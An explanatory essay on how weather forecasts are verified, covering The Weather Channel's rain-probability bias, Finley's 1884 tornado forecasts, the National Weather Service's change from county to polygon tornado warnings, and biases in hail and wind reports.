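If the hourly chances had been right, it would have rained during the period at least 20% of the time after a 20% forecast, and more often on days with scattered showers. Scoring the highest hourly chance against rain in the whole period should therefore make the forecasts look too low. The Weather Channel's forecasts looked too high, so using the highest hourly chance can't be the reason.

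The rule understates the exaggeration. If it rained at any time in the scored period on only 5.5% of occasions, it rained in any given hour on at most 5.5%. An hourly chance of 20% was therefore at least 3.6 times too high. If the chance for the period was typically twice the chance for its wettest hour, the hourly figure was about seven times too high.

Seasonal differences support the same conclusion. Rain in one hour is more independent of rain in other hours in summer, so the maximum rule should bias forecasts toward dry weather more in summer than in winter. But same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points from April to September, compared with 2.9 points from October to March.

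The good calibration between 40% and 90% also doesn't establish that the hourly figures behind those forecasts were right. If they were, rain should have been more frequent than forecast, except on days when rain in different hours was strongly correlated. Either the hours were strongly correlated on most of these days, or the hourly figures were too high by roughly the amount needed to offset this difference. The reliability diagram looks the same in both cases.

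This argument assumes that an hourly chance means the chance of rain within that hour. One Econlib reader guessed that the site instead reported the chance of rain over 24 hours if that hour's risk lasted all day. A "20%" hour would then imply only an 11% chance over twelve hours, even if the risk stayed at its peak throughout, and the forecasts would look too wet. But the guess doesn't fit the data, because a "60%" hour would imply at most a 37% chance over the same twelve hours, and the 60% forecasts were well calibrated.

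The distance to the gauges doesn't explain the low frequency of rain after the 20% forecasts either. When a gauge is some kilometres away, its record is less closely related to the forecast, which pulls the observed frequencies towards the overall frequency of rain. That was 18% for same-day forecasts, so a closer gauge would probably have recorded rain after even fewer than 5.5% of the 20% forecasts.

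If the company's 20% included drizzle too light to measure, the 0.01 inch cut-off could explain part of why rain was recorded less often than forecast. But for it to explain the whole gap between 20% and 5.5%, nearly three-quarters of the rainy periods after these forecasts would have to have produced only a trace. Rescoring the forecasts with traces counted as rain would test this.

### The shortened same-day period

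The way Bickel and Kim scored same-day forecasts is a more plausible source of wet bias. If the published number still described the whole day, but the researchers counted only the remaining hours, rain would seem less frequent than forecast. The next-day forecasts provide a check because the researchers scored those over the full twelve hours. The mean error in the table is the average forecast minus the frequency of rain.

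| Forecasts | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Mean error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, all year | 23.2% | 18.0% | +5.2 |
| Next day, all year | 24.5% | 21.2% | +3.4 |
| Same day, October–March | 21.0% | 18.1% | +2.9 |
| Next day, October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% | +1.4 |
| Same day, April–September | 26.2% | 17.6% | +8.6 |
| Next day, April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% | +6.4 |

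The mean error is 3.4 percentage points for next-day forecasts, which cover a full period, and 5.2 points for same-day forecasts, which cover a shortened one. If same-day forecasts covering a full period would have had about the same error as next-day forecasts, the shortened period accounts for about 1.8 of the 5.2 points.

A more generous estimate adds back the rain that the shorter period left out. With the shorter period, the frequency of rain fell from 21.2% to 18.0%, or 3.2 points. If the same-day forecasts made no allowance for the missing hours, counting the rain in those hours would reduce the mean error to about 2 points. Some wet bias remains under either estimate.

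The summer figures suggest that the mismatch was real. The average forecast stayed at 26.2% for the shorter period, but the frequency of rain fell by 2.2 points, so the mean error grew by the same amount. The maximum rule may be partly responsible. If summer showers are most likely in the afternoon, the hour with the highest chance of rain is still to come at 11 a.m., so dropping the morning doesn't change the published figure. In winter the average forecast fell by 1.9 points, while the frequency of rain fell by 3.4.

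But the shortened period can't explain why rain followed 20% forecasts only 5.5% of the time. Shortening it removed about 15% of the rainy cases overall. If it removed the same share after 20% forecasts, rain would still have followed them only about 6.5% of the time over the full period. Bickel and Kim also found that the next-day forecasts of 20% and below were miscalibrated, and no hours were missing from those.

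### Thirteen million forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and added the National Weather Service and the company CustomWeather. They matched 12.8 million forecasts to records from 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They collected the forecasts at 6 p.m. Eastern time and left out the same-day ones, which removed the problem of shortened periods.

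The three providers' rain forecasts covered different hours. The Weather Channel's forecast still covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time. The Weather Service's forecast covered noon to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on the East Coast in winter but 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the West Coast. CustomWeather's forecast covered the whole 24-hour day. The researchers checked each forecast against rain during the hours it covered.

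| Provider | Frequency of rain in its period | Next-day mean error, October–March | Next-day mean error, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 22% | −1.7 points | −3.0 points |
| The Weather Channel | 22% | +3.2 points | +0.6 points |
| CustomWeather | 31–32% | −3.0 points | −6.4 points |

Bickel and colleagues compared the providers' skill scores rather than their raw Brier scores because rain within a 24-hour period is a different event from rain within a 12-hour period.

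The Weather Service's summary page left out chances of 0% and usually left out 10% as well. The researchers read a blank as 0%, as they thought most users would, so some of the service's apparent dry bias may come from 10% forecasts counted as 0%.

The Weather Service had more skill than The Weather Channel in almost every region. For next-day forecasts from October to March, its skill score was 47%, compared with 42% for The Weather Channel. Two of the three exceptions were in the West, where the two providers' hours differed most. The result held in the Northeast, where the hours were the same, so the difference in hours doesn't explain it. But if The Weather Channel was still publishing its highest hourly chance of rain, as its later manual suggests, the researchers scored its forecasts on a different event from the one they described, while scoring the Weather Service's on the right one,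 and some of the gap could come from that.

By the second study, The Weather Channel's average wet bias had mostly disappeared. Its next-day error from April to September fell from 6.4 points in the first study to 0.6, and its forecasts for three to seven days ahead had become too dry on average. When it gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time.

The maximum rule would produce both the drier summers and the 84%. But the other two providers' forecasts also looked drier in summer, and the Weather Service's middle probabilities were too low as well, which the researchers attribute partly to rounding. These patterns are therefore weak evidence that The Weather Channel used the maximum rule.

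A small average error does not mean that the low forecasts had improved, because low forecasts that are too high and middling ones that are too low can cancel in the average. Bickel, Floehr and Kim's conference paper, also titled *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, covers the first of the two years. The next-day mean error that year was only 1.4 points, but forecasts of 20% and below were still significantly miscalibrated and had negative skill.

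### Deliberate caution or forecasting software

Event mismatch can explain only part of the same-day bias, so two other explanations remain. The popular one is that the company exaggerated on purpose. The writer Nate Silver made this case in a magazine article, much of which Curry (2012) reproduces in *The weatherman is not a moron*. Silver argued that people don't mind when a forecast of rain turns into a fine day, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Rose, by then a former vice president of the company, told Silver that if its forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation", "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib, Silver calls the bias deliberate and adds that the company was willing to admit it.

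On this account, the published 20% did not match the forecasters' belief about any event, whether for an hour or a day, so it failed Murphy's test of consistency. Scoring it over a different period would not fix that.

Bickel and Kim had suggested another explanation, based on what Rose told them about the software. The company's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the chance of rain directly. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program didn't distinguish 5% from 20%, and a forecaster who changed the description to a dry one could leave the number far too high.

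The two explanations are compatible, since a company that prefers to overstate the chance of rain has little reason to fix a program that overstates it. Each also has some independent support. The company deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it thought users would take them as a sign of ignorance, so it was willing to adjust its probabilities to suit its audience. The site gave a same-day chance of 10% only 2,469 times, compared with 4,316 times for 0% and 4,930 for 20%, which lends some support to the software explanation. But a policy of raising low chances to 20% would produce the same gap.

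Computers produced the forecasts for seven to nine days ahead without human editing. These forecasts were 1.5 points too dry at seven days and 5.2 points too wet at eight. The eight-day forecasts had the same average error as the same-day forecasts, but the pattern was different because nearly a quarter of the eight-day forecasts were 60%. Separating the effects of policy and software would require the short-range numbers from before and after the forecasters' edits, along with the descriptions they changed.

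Newer evidence of wet bias also needs careful reading. In *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, written for the British consumer group Which?, Rhodes reports that BBC Weather and the Met Office gave rain a better-than-even chance 17% of the time on average, while it rained only 12% of the time. The figures come from a study in Reading that, according to the University of Reading's *Met Office vs BBC Weather*, compares forecasts with observations every three hours. Rhodes concludes that the apps overestimated the chance of rain, but a calibrated forecaster could produce the same two figures. For example, if the forecast is 60% on 17% of occasions and 2% on the rest, and both probabilities are accurate, it will rain about 12% of the time.

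## Tornado warnings: how dividing up the map changes the score

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published results from an experimental tornado forecasting programme. More than 95% of the forecasts counted as correct, but two months later a critic showed that Finley would have scored even better by never forecasting a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the first substantive work on forecast verification methods to the argument that followed.

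The argument was first about arithmetic, but soon turned to how the map should be divided. Each tornado forecast covers an area and a period, so changing the areas changes how many forecasts there are to get right. The National Weather Service redrew its warning areas in 2007, which makes its scores before and after that year hard to compare.

### Finley's 2,803 forecasts

Finley divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. Twice a day from March to May 1884, he forecast whether conditions in each district would be "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly inside the district during the period, and an "unfavorable" one if none did.

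| Forecast | Tornado recorded | No tornado recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "Favorable" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| "Unfavorable" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert, a geologist, replied that always forecasting no tornado would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

Finley's scoring also changed the event. "Favorable for tornadoes" describes the conditions, and conditions can be favourable without a tornado forming. Tornadoes followed 28% of the "favorable" forecasts and 0.85% of the "unfavorable" ones, so the forecasts did carry information. Used as probabilities, those two percentages would have had a Brier skill score of 14%, although Finley could not have known them in advance. (The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure in 1885 that gives the same figure, 65 years before Brier's paper.)

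The odds of a hit rather than a false alarm were 28 to 72. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, overstates the forecasts' success by giving these odds as roughly 45 to 1. The 45 is actually the odds of a tornado after a "favorable" forecast divided by the odds after an "unfavorable" one.

The tornado record was also incomplete. Finley acknowledged that his more than 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts, and some reports had not arrived when he published. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

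### Adding quiet districts and cutting up busy ones

Most of Finley's 96.6% comes from correct negatives, and their number depends on which places and periods the forecasts cover. If he had also made forecasts for places and months that rarely have tornadoes, adding 8,000 district-periods with no tornado and no forecast of one, his accuracy would have risen to 99.1% even though he knew no more about tornadoes.

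Gilbert proposed leaving the correct negatives out. His "ratio of verification", which meteorologists now call the critical success index, is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28 / (28 + 23 + 72) = 23%.

Adding quiet districts doesn't change this figure, and a forecaster who never forecasts a tornado gets zero.

Gilbert was still dissatisfied, because some hits are luck, and lucky hits are more common when the event is common. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times, and tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 periods, so placing his forecasts at random would produce about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits on average. Gilbert subtracted this number from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 21.6%. The philosopher Charles Peirce instead took the share of tornado periods that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which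 gives 52.3%.

The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting each district into four, if every forecast still covers the whole old district and tornadoes affect only one quarter of it.

| | Finley's districts | 8,000 quiet district-periods added | Each district cut into four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| False alarms | 72 | 72 | 372 |
| Misses | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Correct negatives | 2,680 | 10,680 | 10,789 |
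| Accuracy | 96.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy of never forecasting a tornado | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Critical success index | 22.8% | 22.8% | 6.6% |
| Gilbert's measure corrected for luck | 21.6% | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Peirce's measure | 52.3% | 54.2% | 51.6% |

On the finer map, each hit becomes one hit and three false alarms, so the critical success index falls by more than two-thirds although the forecasts and the tornadoes are the same. Gilbert's measures solve the problem of empty territory, but they still depend on the size of the districts where tornadoes occur. Peirce's measure hardly changes, but only because it barely penalises false alarms when most periods are quiet. The 372 false alarms on the finer map lower the forecaster's score by about three percentage points.

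Curtis saw the effect of district size in 1887, when he checked Finley's forecasts for June 1885. According to Murphy, the critical success index was 21% when Curtis scored each district separately, and 40% when he included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations. Curtis concluded that fixed districts were unsuitable and proposed a 400-by-600-mile rectangle that forecasters would place each day wherever they expected tornadoes. He recognised that a larger rectangle would contain more tornadoes but might be less useful because it would alarm more people.

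### From counties to polygons

The National Weather Service adopted something like Curtis's movable district 120 years later. Before October 1, 2007, it issued tornado warnings for whole counties. Since then, its forecasters have drawn a polygon around the area they expect the storm to threaten, usually for the next 30 to 60 minutes.

The National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009) gives the counting rules for both systems. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) explains how the service turned the counts into a detection rate.

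| | County warnings | Polygon warnings |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one warning | Each county named | Each polygon |
| Verified warning | A tornado anywhere in the county while the warning is in force | A tornado anywhere in the polygon while the warning is in force |
| False alarm | A warned county with no tornado | A polygon with no tornado |
| Credit for detecting a tornado | Full credit if a warning was in force at any time during the tornado | The share of the tornado's minutes that had a warning |
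| Lead time | From the warning to the start of the tornado in that county, or zero if the warning came late or never | Worked out for each minute of the track, with zero for unwarned minutes |

The new polygon rules are more generous in some cases and stricter in others. Suppose a forecaster warns three counties and a tornado stays in one of them. The county rules counted this as one verified warning and two false alarms. If the forecaster instead draws one polygon that covers parts of all three counties and the tornado occurs inside it, the new rules count one verified warning and no false alarms. But if the tornado touches down in one of those counties just outside the polygon, the new rules count a miss where the county rules counted a hit. The polygon also counts as a false alarm if no other tornado occurs inside it.

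Late warnings also now earn less credit. A forecaster whose first warning came halfway through a 20-minute tornado used to get full credit for detection and now gets about half.

The lead times are even harder to compare. Under the county rules, a warning issued ten minutes before a tornado had a ten-minute lead time. Under the polygon rules, if that tornado lasts for 20 one-minute points, the points have lead times from 10 to 29 minutes, with an average of 19.5. A second tornado that lasts for a single point and has no warning, and so counts as zero lead time, would lower the average to 9.8 minutes if each tornado counts equally, but only to 18.6 minutes if each point does. The 2009 procedures describe an average over points, while Brooks and Correia describe an average over tornadoes.

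The polygon system also counts hits in two ways. The false alarm ratio is the share of warning polygons that were false alarms, while the detection rate is the share of tornado reports that fell inside a polygon. Stumpf, Karstens and Rothfusz (2015), in *Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, point out that the official critical success index combines the two. Suppose five of ten polygons verify, and 15 of 20 reports fall inside a polygon. The false alarm ratio is 50% and the detection rate is 75%, so the official formula gives an index of 43%. With the same five false alarms and five misses, the index would be 33% if hits were counted as polygons (five) and 60% if they were counted as reports (15).

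### The same tornadoes scored both ways

For several years before the change, forecasters had been adding polygons to their county warnings, though the county remained the official warning area. Waters could therefore score the 2005 tornadoes both ways in *Verification of National Weather Service Warnings Using Geographic Information Systems*, and found that 76% had a warning when scored by county and 57% when scored by polygon. Joining county scores to later polygon scores without adjustment would have shown a fall of 19 percentage points even if forecasters had changed nothing.

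The gap probably exaggerates what would happen after the switch, because many forecasters still thought in terms of counties and some drew polygons that roughly followed county lines. In a 2005 trial, 23 offices trained their forecasters to ignore county boundaries. Their polygons caught 66% of tornadoes, compared with 52% at other offices. But the 23 offices had volunteered, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

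In 2005, forecasters issued some tornado warnings to alert people to the extreme winds around the eyes of hurricanes rather than to tornadoes, because tornado warnings spread quickly. These warnings covered up to 6,800 square miles, compared with about 350 for a typical tornado warning, and were scored as tornado forecasts.

Polygons scored worse on detection, but they alarmed far fewer people unnecessarily. Waters found that polygons reduced the falsely warned area by 72% in the first nine months of 2005.

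### Three decades of warnings

Brooks and Correia compared the two periods by ignoring the official definitions and measuring the share of tornadoes that had a warning before they began. That share rose from 26% in 1986 to 68% in 2007, and was 67% in 2008, the first full year of polygon warnings. They saw no break at the changeover.

The change of area may still have had an effect. The researchers used the same timing rule throughout, but to count as warned, a tornado in 2006 only had to be in a warned county, while one in 2008 had to be inside a polygon. Forecasters may have drawn their polygons well enough to offset this stricter requirement, as Waters expected, or other improvements may have hidden its effect.

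The consistent definition also changes how to interpret the rise in official lead time. The county-era average counted every unwarned tornado as zero minutes, so it equaled the average lead time of tornadoes with an advance warning multiplied by the share of tornadoes that had one. Before 2012, lead time for tornadoes with an advance warning showed no significant trend and averaged 18.8 minutes. If it had averaged exactly 18.8 minutes in both 1986 and 2006, the official average would still have risen from 4.9 to 12.5 minutes, because forecasters gave advance warning of a larger share of tornadoes.

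The statistics changed sharply in 2012. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 47% in 2014, and the average lead time for those tornadoes fell to 15.6 minutes over 2012–16. The usual length of a warning dropped from 45 minutes to 30, and the false alarm ratio also fell. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters' underlying skill was about the same, but that they had become more reluctant to warn after the calls for fewer false alarms that followed the tornadoes of spring 2011.

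That conclusion depends partly on a model that requires a count of correct negatives, which are the storms a forecaster considered and rightly left unwarned. Nobody records these, so Brooks and Correia assumed that tornadoes made up 10% of the cases forecasters considered. They call the figure arbitrary but say that changing it would alter the numbers, not the pattern. A second comparison uses the critical success index, which doesn't require correct negatives, and also suggests little change in skill.

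Even for a single year, the detection rate depends on how detection is defined. In 2011, 70% of tornadoes had a warning before they began, and 79% had one before they ended. The official figure, which gives partial credit, was 75%, according to Schoor, Gibbs and Camp's *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. By 2013 the official rate had fallen to 57%. The false alarm ratio changed much less, from 73% in 2010–12 to 70% in 2015–17.

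The service has official targets for all three measures, including a lead time of 13 minutes. A recent evaluation by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that since fiscal year 2011 the service had met its false alarm target in 9 of 12 years but had consistently missed its targets for detection and lead time. We would expect this pattern if forecasters had become more reluctant to warn, so it isn't good evidence that they had become worse at recognising tornadoes.

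*Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that the targets also ignore a tornado's strength. More than 86% of US tornadoes from 2008 to 2017 were in the two weakest of six damage classes, so they dominate the national detection rate. For many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes in the third-strongest class, but only 60–70% of the weakest ones.

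### Close calls

If a tornado touches down a mile outside the polygon, or five minutes after the warning expires, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as if the sky had been clear. In a 2007 article, *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Barnes and colleagues objected that a yes-or-no count puts near misses in the same category as warnings that nothing followed, although people who saw the storm pass nearby may think the warning was justified. They proposed a finer scale.

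The change to polygons strengthens their case, because some of these close calls would have been hits before October 2007, when the tornado only had to be in the warned county.

The idea of giving credit for near misses goes back to the Finley affair. Hazen complained in 1887 that Gilbert's ratio did not account for how far outside a district a tornado had occurred, and he weighted tornadoes by their distance from the district's centre. The forecasts for June 1885 scored 49% by this method. Meteorologists now have many scores that give similar credit to rain forecasts with small errors in location.

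A storm can also be a near miss if it produces damaging hail or wind, which have their own thresholds, but no tornado. The 2009 procedures let users of the service's statistics choose how to count such a storm. The tornado warning is a false alarm if they score tornadoes separately, but the hail or wind verifies it if they score all severe thunderstorms and tornadoes together.

The main objection to giving credit for close calls is that it would encourage forecasters to issue larger and longer warnings. Stumpf and colleagues argue that the polygon rules already reward "casting a wide net". One tornado verifies a polygon of any size, and an unverified polygon counts as one false alarm whether it covers a town or half a state. A larger, longer warning is therefore more likely to include a tornado, and the penalty is no greater if it doesn't.

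Credit for near misses would increase that reward. Doubling both dimensions of a 20-by-40 km warning adds 2,400 km² in which a tornado would verify it. If a tornado within 10 km of the edge also counts, the same doubling adds 3,600 km². A tornado is less likely in the extra area because it is farther from the expected path, but including it doesn't lower the forecaster's score.

A scorer could reduce this problem by not counting close calls as false alarms, while still counting the tornado as a miss because the people it hit had no warning. Larger warnings would then get no extra credit for detection, but they would still lower the false alarm ratio.

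How much forecasters would respond is uncertain. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) says that scores do not set the criteria for rating individual forecasters, although managers may use them as a sign of excellence or of a need for improvement. But the changes in 2012 suggest that warnings across the country can change within a year when priorities change.

Stumpf and colleagues propose a method that gives credit for near misses but penalizes larger warning areas. They divide the map into 1 km² squares and score every square each minute. A warned square is a hit if it is within 5 km of a tornado. The margin allows for errors in the reports and for people who would want a warning if a tornado came that close. They leave out unwarned squares that are outside storms and away from any tornado, because correct negatives would otherwise far outnumber the other counts, as they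 did in Finley's table.

The method was tested on a storm that crossed Alabama on April 27, 2011 and produced two violent tornadoes. All six official warnings verified, so the official false alarm ratio was zero, but the ratio calculated on the grid was 99%.

The 99% is misleading too, because a square counts as falsely warned while the tornado is still on its way there. The researchers also followed each square through time and counted the time before the tornado arrived as lead time. By this method, the warnings falsely covered 10,304 km², and squares that the tornadoes never came near spent an average of 39.8 minutes under warning.

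In *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs*, Stumpf and Smith applied grid scoring to all the polygon tornado warnings from October 2007 to the end of 2015. The critical success index slowly improved because the false alarm ratio fell slightly, even though the official detection rate dropped sharply after 2011. The shorter warnings introduced in 2012 may have contributed to both results, since they leave fewer places under warning after the danger has passed but also cover fewer tornadoes.

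## Hail and wind forecasts: what counts as severe, and who reports it

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, publishes outlooks that give the chance of large hail, damaging wind and tornadoes across the United States. Each probability applies to an area of fixed size around a point, which avoids the trouble with counties and polygons. But hail counts only if it is large enough and somebody reports it. In 2010 the Weather Service raised the size threshold, and the sizes people reported seem to have risen too.

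### Within 25 miles of a point

The Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* defines an outlook probability as the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a given point during the outlook period. A circle of that radius covers about 1,960 square miles. The probability applies to an area, like the chance of rain somewhere in a county, but the area is centred on the reader's location. The chance of hail at a single address would be very small even on a dangerous day.

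Hail is severe at 1 inch across or more, and a thunderstorm gust at 50 knots (58 mph) or more. The Storm Prediction Center calls hail "significant" from 2 inches and wind from 65 knots (75 mph). The first day's outlook period ends at 1200 UTC the next morning, and updates during the day cover only the remaining hours.

The Storm Prediction Center's *Jun 26, 2025 1630 UTC Day 1 Convective Outlook* (2025) gave a 5% chance of severe hail to an area of 70,171 square miles that included Atlanta and 13.6 million people. If 5% was the right probability throughout the area, on average about 3,500 square miles would lie within 25 miles of severe hail. A single report covers up to 1,960 square miles, so the observed frequency would be 2.8% with one report and 5.6% with two reports far apart.

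The Storm Prediction Center's explanations mix up hail and reports of hail. Its older *SPC Probabilistic Outlook Information* defines the probability as the chance of one or more "events" within 25 miles, but then explains a 15% hail forecast as a 15% chance of one or more "reports". Events and reports differ wherever hail falls and nobody reports it.

Until March 2026, the center's forecasters hatched areas with at least a 10% chance of significant severe weather. They now draw intensity levels, two for hail and three for wind, which describe how extreme the hail or wind is likely to be if it is severe. A scorer can therefore test the levels only where severe weather occurred, and only over many cases. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026) also added wind probabilities of 75% and 90%, but left the basic thresholds for severe weather at 1 inch for hail and 50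 knots for wind.

The probabilities therefore refer to the same event before and after the revision, but the category labels do not. Bentley says in *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks* that the categories will be as frequent as before and that an "Enhanced" risk will stay "Enhanced", but the conversion tables in the same slides show an exception. A 30% chance of hail with no sign of significant hail used to be "Enhanced" and is now "Slight", one level lower.

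### From a penny to a quarter

Until January 5, 2010, the National Weather Service classified hail as severe if it was at least 0.75 inch across, the diameter of a penny. It then raised the threshold to 1 inch because research had found that smaller stones don't cause significant damage, according to the American Meteorological Society's *NWS Increases Severe Hail Threshold*. The agency's *Service Change Notice 09-52* (2009) calls 1-inch hail quarter size, although a quarter is 0.955 inch across. Offices in the Central and Western regions had already been using the 1-inch threshold for warnings as an experiment.

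When the threshold for severe hail rose to 1 inch in January 2010, most of the hail that used to qualify no longer did. MemphisWeather's *Severe hail criteria changing in January 2010* (2009) cites a test in which only 35% of the Eastern Region's hail reports reached 1 inch. *Evolution of the atmosphere during hail events over central Florida* (Paxton, Barron and colleagues, 2011) gives a share of about 30% for 2008 and 2009. The Weather Service expected about 40% of severe thunderstorm warnings to become unnecessary. The number of 25-mile circles with severe hail should fall by less than the number of reports, because a circle with five small stones and one large one still counts.

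A lower base rate can improve a forecaster's Brier score while making their calibration worse. Suppose hail of at least 0.75 inch follows 15% of a forecaster's 15% forecasts, but hail that meets the new threshold follows only 7.5% of them. If the forecaster keeps saying 15%, the forecasts are twice as high as they should be, yet the expected Brier score improves from 0.128 to 0.075. Switching to 5%, the nearest level the center allows, would improve it only slightly more, to 0.070.

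Skill scores allow for the base rate, but they don't remove the break caused by raising the hail threshold to 1 inch. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored the outlooks from 2009 to 2016 and judged each one by the hail threshold then in force. This is fair to the forecasters, but it means the 2009 scores are for a different event from the later ones. In one of their two analyses, hail skill was somewhat higher in 2009 than in most later years. They note that severe hail was also more common that year because of the lower threshold. Their reference forecast uses the frequency of severe weather from 1982 to 2011, almost all of it before the change. If that frequency includes hail under 1 inch, the reference is too high for the later years, which makes the outlooks' skill scores slightly too high.

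Counting only hail of at least 1 inch in every year would correct for the threshold change only if people had kept reporting sizes in the same way. Allen and Tippett (2015), in *The Characteristics of United States Hail Reports*, found signs that they had not. From 2005–09 to 2010–14, the number of days with hail from 0.75 inch to just under 1 inch fell by more than half, as one would expect if offices stopped collecting reports that no longer mattered. But days with hail of 1 inch or more became more common, which the threshold change alone can't explain.

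Allen and Tippett doubt that the hail grew. They suspect that people were adding a quarter to half an inch to the sizes they reported, possibly so that warnings would verify. Forecasters may also have searched harder, because penny-sized hail no longer verified a warning after 2010, and an office had a reason to keep calling until somebody reported quarter-sized (1-inch) hail. Either way, reports of 1-inch hail from before and after 2010 are not comparable.

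Allen and Tippett recommend thresholds well away from the official ones. Reports of hail 2 inches or larger were far fewer but steadier over the last two decades of their record. They also recommend counting hail days, counting each grid square at most once a day however many people report the storm. National hail days show no trend from 1990 to 2014, while the number of reports rose steeply. The center's 25-mile event has the same advantage, since one report and twenty reports in a circle count the same.

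### Who reports the hail

An observer can see a tornado on the Great Plains from 10 to 20 miles away, and the Weather Service often surveys the damage afterwards. A hail report requires someone to be there during the storm or soon after it. More than three-quarters of the 266,282 hail reports from 1955 to 2014 date from the last 20 years of that period, an increase that reflects changes in observation more than changes in hail.

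The observers differ from place to place. From 1998 to 2014, county and state officials supplied about half the reports around Atlanta, a pattern Allen and Tippett found nowhere else in the country. In southern Texas and along the Gulf Coast, law enforcement supplied 60–80% of the reports, though there were fairly few. Nationally, the law enforcement share fell from 20% of each year's reports in the early 2000s to less than 5%.

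Adjusting for population wouldn't remove these differences. In and around the Texas Panhandle, most counties lost residents over the last two decades of the record, but hail reports increased and clustered more along roads. Allen and Tippett suggest mobile phones and storm chasers as the reasons. Chasers supply 4.2% of reports of hail 3 inches or larger, about four times their share of all hail reports.

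The time of day also affects reporting, although the evidence is less clear. On the northern Plains, reports between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. increased by 7–11% in recent decades, while in the East the peak moved later. Changes in who was watching could explain some of these shifts. Researchers also expect people to miss more hail at night, when they are asleep or can't see it.

Few observers measure hailstones. Most compare them with a coin or a ball, so the recorded sizes cluster at the sizes of familiar objects, as Wendt and Jirak explain in *An Hourly Climatology of Operational MRMS MESH-Diagnosed Severe and Significant Hail*. The old and new thresholds each match the size of a different familiar object, so a small change in how people judge borderline stones can move many reports across a threshold. Reports can also give the wrong time or place. In *Verification of the MESH Product over the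 Canadian Prairies*, Brimelow and Taylor cite a finding that about 25% of official US hail reports had no strong radar echo at the reported time.

Wind reports have similar faults. Some gusts are measured by instruments, but others are estimated or inferred from damage, and Herman and colleagues are particularly concerned about severe wind reports. An observer who overestimates gusts by 20% will report a 49 mph gust as severe. In their study, wind outlooks had the highest skill of the three hazards at the ordinary severe threshold (9.3%, against 7.6% for hail and 4.9% for tornadoes), but no skill at the threshold for significant wind. Errors in the record may have contributed, but so did the forecast format, which allowed only a 0% or 10% chance of significant wind.

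### The same forecasts scored on radar

Weather radar provides a second record of hail. An algorithm estimates the largest hailstone from the strength of the storm's echo above the freezing level. Its designers deliberately set the estimates high, so that 75% of observed stones would be smaller. Researchers therefore count hail as severe only when the estimate reaches 29 mm (1.14 inches).

Wendt and Jirak compared radar data with hail reports for 2012–19 by counting the hours each year in which a grid square had severe hail. Even in the more populated parts of the Plains, radar showed two to four times as many hours as the reports did. The ratio was higher where few people live, and across much of the High Plains the difference was about 20 hours a year. Unreported hail accounts for only part of the difference. In the Southeast, for example, some of the hail that radar detects aloft probably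 melts on the way down.

In *Exploration of the NSSL Maximum Expected Size of Hail (MESH) Product*, Melick, Jirak and colleagues scored one set of forecasts against both records. The forecasts came from an experiment in May and June 2014, used the same 25-mile event as the official outlooks, and covered 17 days with complete radar data. The researchers used the radar estimates twice, first unfiltered and then with isolated spots of hail removed.

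| Record | Frequency of severe hail after a 5% forecast | Critical success index, counting 15% or more as a "yes" | Grid points with radar hail but no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | close to 5% | just over 0.2 | not applicable |
| Filtered radar | close to 5% | just over 0.2 | about 40% |
| Unfiltered radar | about 20% | over 0.3 | about 60% |

The forecasts were well calibrated up to 15% when scored against reports, but somewhat too low at 30%, where hail was reported about 40% of the time. They were too low at every level when scored against unfiltered radar, which showed hail four times as often as forecast at the 5% level.

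The filter smooths the radar map over only about 1 km, but it has a large effect because one spot of radar hail counts as an event at every grid point within 40 km. A false spot a kilometre wide can therefore turn about 5,000 km² into a hail area. The filter also removes some real hail, since unfiltered radar matched 85–90% of the grid points with reports and filtered radar matched only 65–70%.

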